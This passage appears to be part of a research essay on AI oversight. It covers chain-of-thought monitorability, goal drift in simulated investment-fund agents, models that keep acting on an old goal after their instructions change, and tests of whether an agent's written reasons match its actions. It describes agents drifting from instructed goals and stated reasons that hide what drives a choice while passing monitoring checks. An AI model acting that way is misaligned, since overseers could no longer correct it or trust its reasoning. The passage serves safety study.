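*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a way to track whether reading a model's reasoning still works as a safeguard. It treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions that must all hold, with an indicator for each. When several indicators show a problem, monitoring first failed at the earliest of those conditions.

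### Agents that drift from their stated goal

A written goal can also lose its influence during a long task, even though it remains in the agent's instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The models then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but did not instruct them to switch to it.

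The group measured drift as the fall, under pressure, in the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal. An agent that invests 80% this way without pressure and 60% with it has a drift score of 0.2. With profit as the goal and a plain instruction, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. An instruction that stressed the goal and told the model to ignore the alternative reduced drift substantially. With that instruction, the best agent followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

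In another experiment, models had to pursue a temporary goal, such as making money, before returning to their main goal of cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued the temporary goal, the more they drifted from the main one. The group also found that drift rose as models became more prone to continue patterns in their own record. Like the agent that hoarded keys, these models competently kept pursuing a means after it had stopped serving the end, but their wrong goal came from their record and not from training.

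Newer models resist ordinary pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the profit test and found almost no drift in models from 2025. GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, did drift. But when newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests. Some models identified the correct goal and put new money into suitable stocks, but didn't sell the unsuitable ones they already held.

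Part of this came from unclear wording. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently once it was told explicitly that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to go toward that goal. For most other models, the clearer wording made little difference.

Menon and colleagues also ran something close to the goal-file test that follows from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument. They gave the models the goal of maximizing profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the instructions to minimizing emissions and left the record of earlier decisions unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually did. So a stored goal can control an agent, but storing it and showing it to the model at every step doesn't guarantee that it will.

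### Testing a written goal

The claim that goals are safer when stored as text combines several claims about the text. Suppose a robot trained on large red cubes and small blue ones is told to "take the larger cube" and writes down a reason for its choice. That reason could be accurate, could be incomplete, or could have no effect on what the robot does, and each possibility needs its own test.

| State of the text | Example | Test |
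|---|---|---|
| Accurate | It writes "I'm taking the red cube" and takes the small red one | Compare what it writes with what it does when size and colour come apart |
| Incomplete | It writes only about size, but takes the larger cube only if it is red | Change the colour, keep the sizes, and see whether the action changes while the stated reason doesn't |
| Without effect | It writes "the larger cube" but reaches for whichever cube is red | Change "larger" to "smaller" in the text and see whether the action changes |

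A robot can accurately write down a wrong goal, as in the first example, where a person can see the mistake in time to stop the arm. Stopping the robot only requires that the text predict the action, as it did when Hu and Clune halted their agent. Correcting the robot by rewriting its goal also requires that the action depend on the text. AutoVLA's reasoning would be more useful for stopping a robot than for correcting it.

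Text can also influence what an agent does without fully controlling it, as in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. An edit to the text that works in one scene may fail in another where the image, the instruction or a long record of past actions favours a different goal. Edits therefore need testing in scenes where these conflict with the text.

The hardest problem to find is text that leaves out something influencing the agent's choice. An experimenter who suspects that colour matters can vary it, just as one who plants a hint knows what to look for in the reasoning. If nobody suspects colour, a robot that writes sensibly about size and takes the large red cube will pass every check that uses the training scenes.
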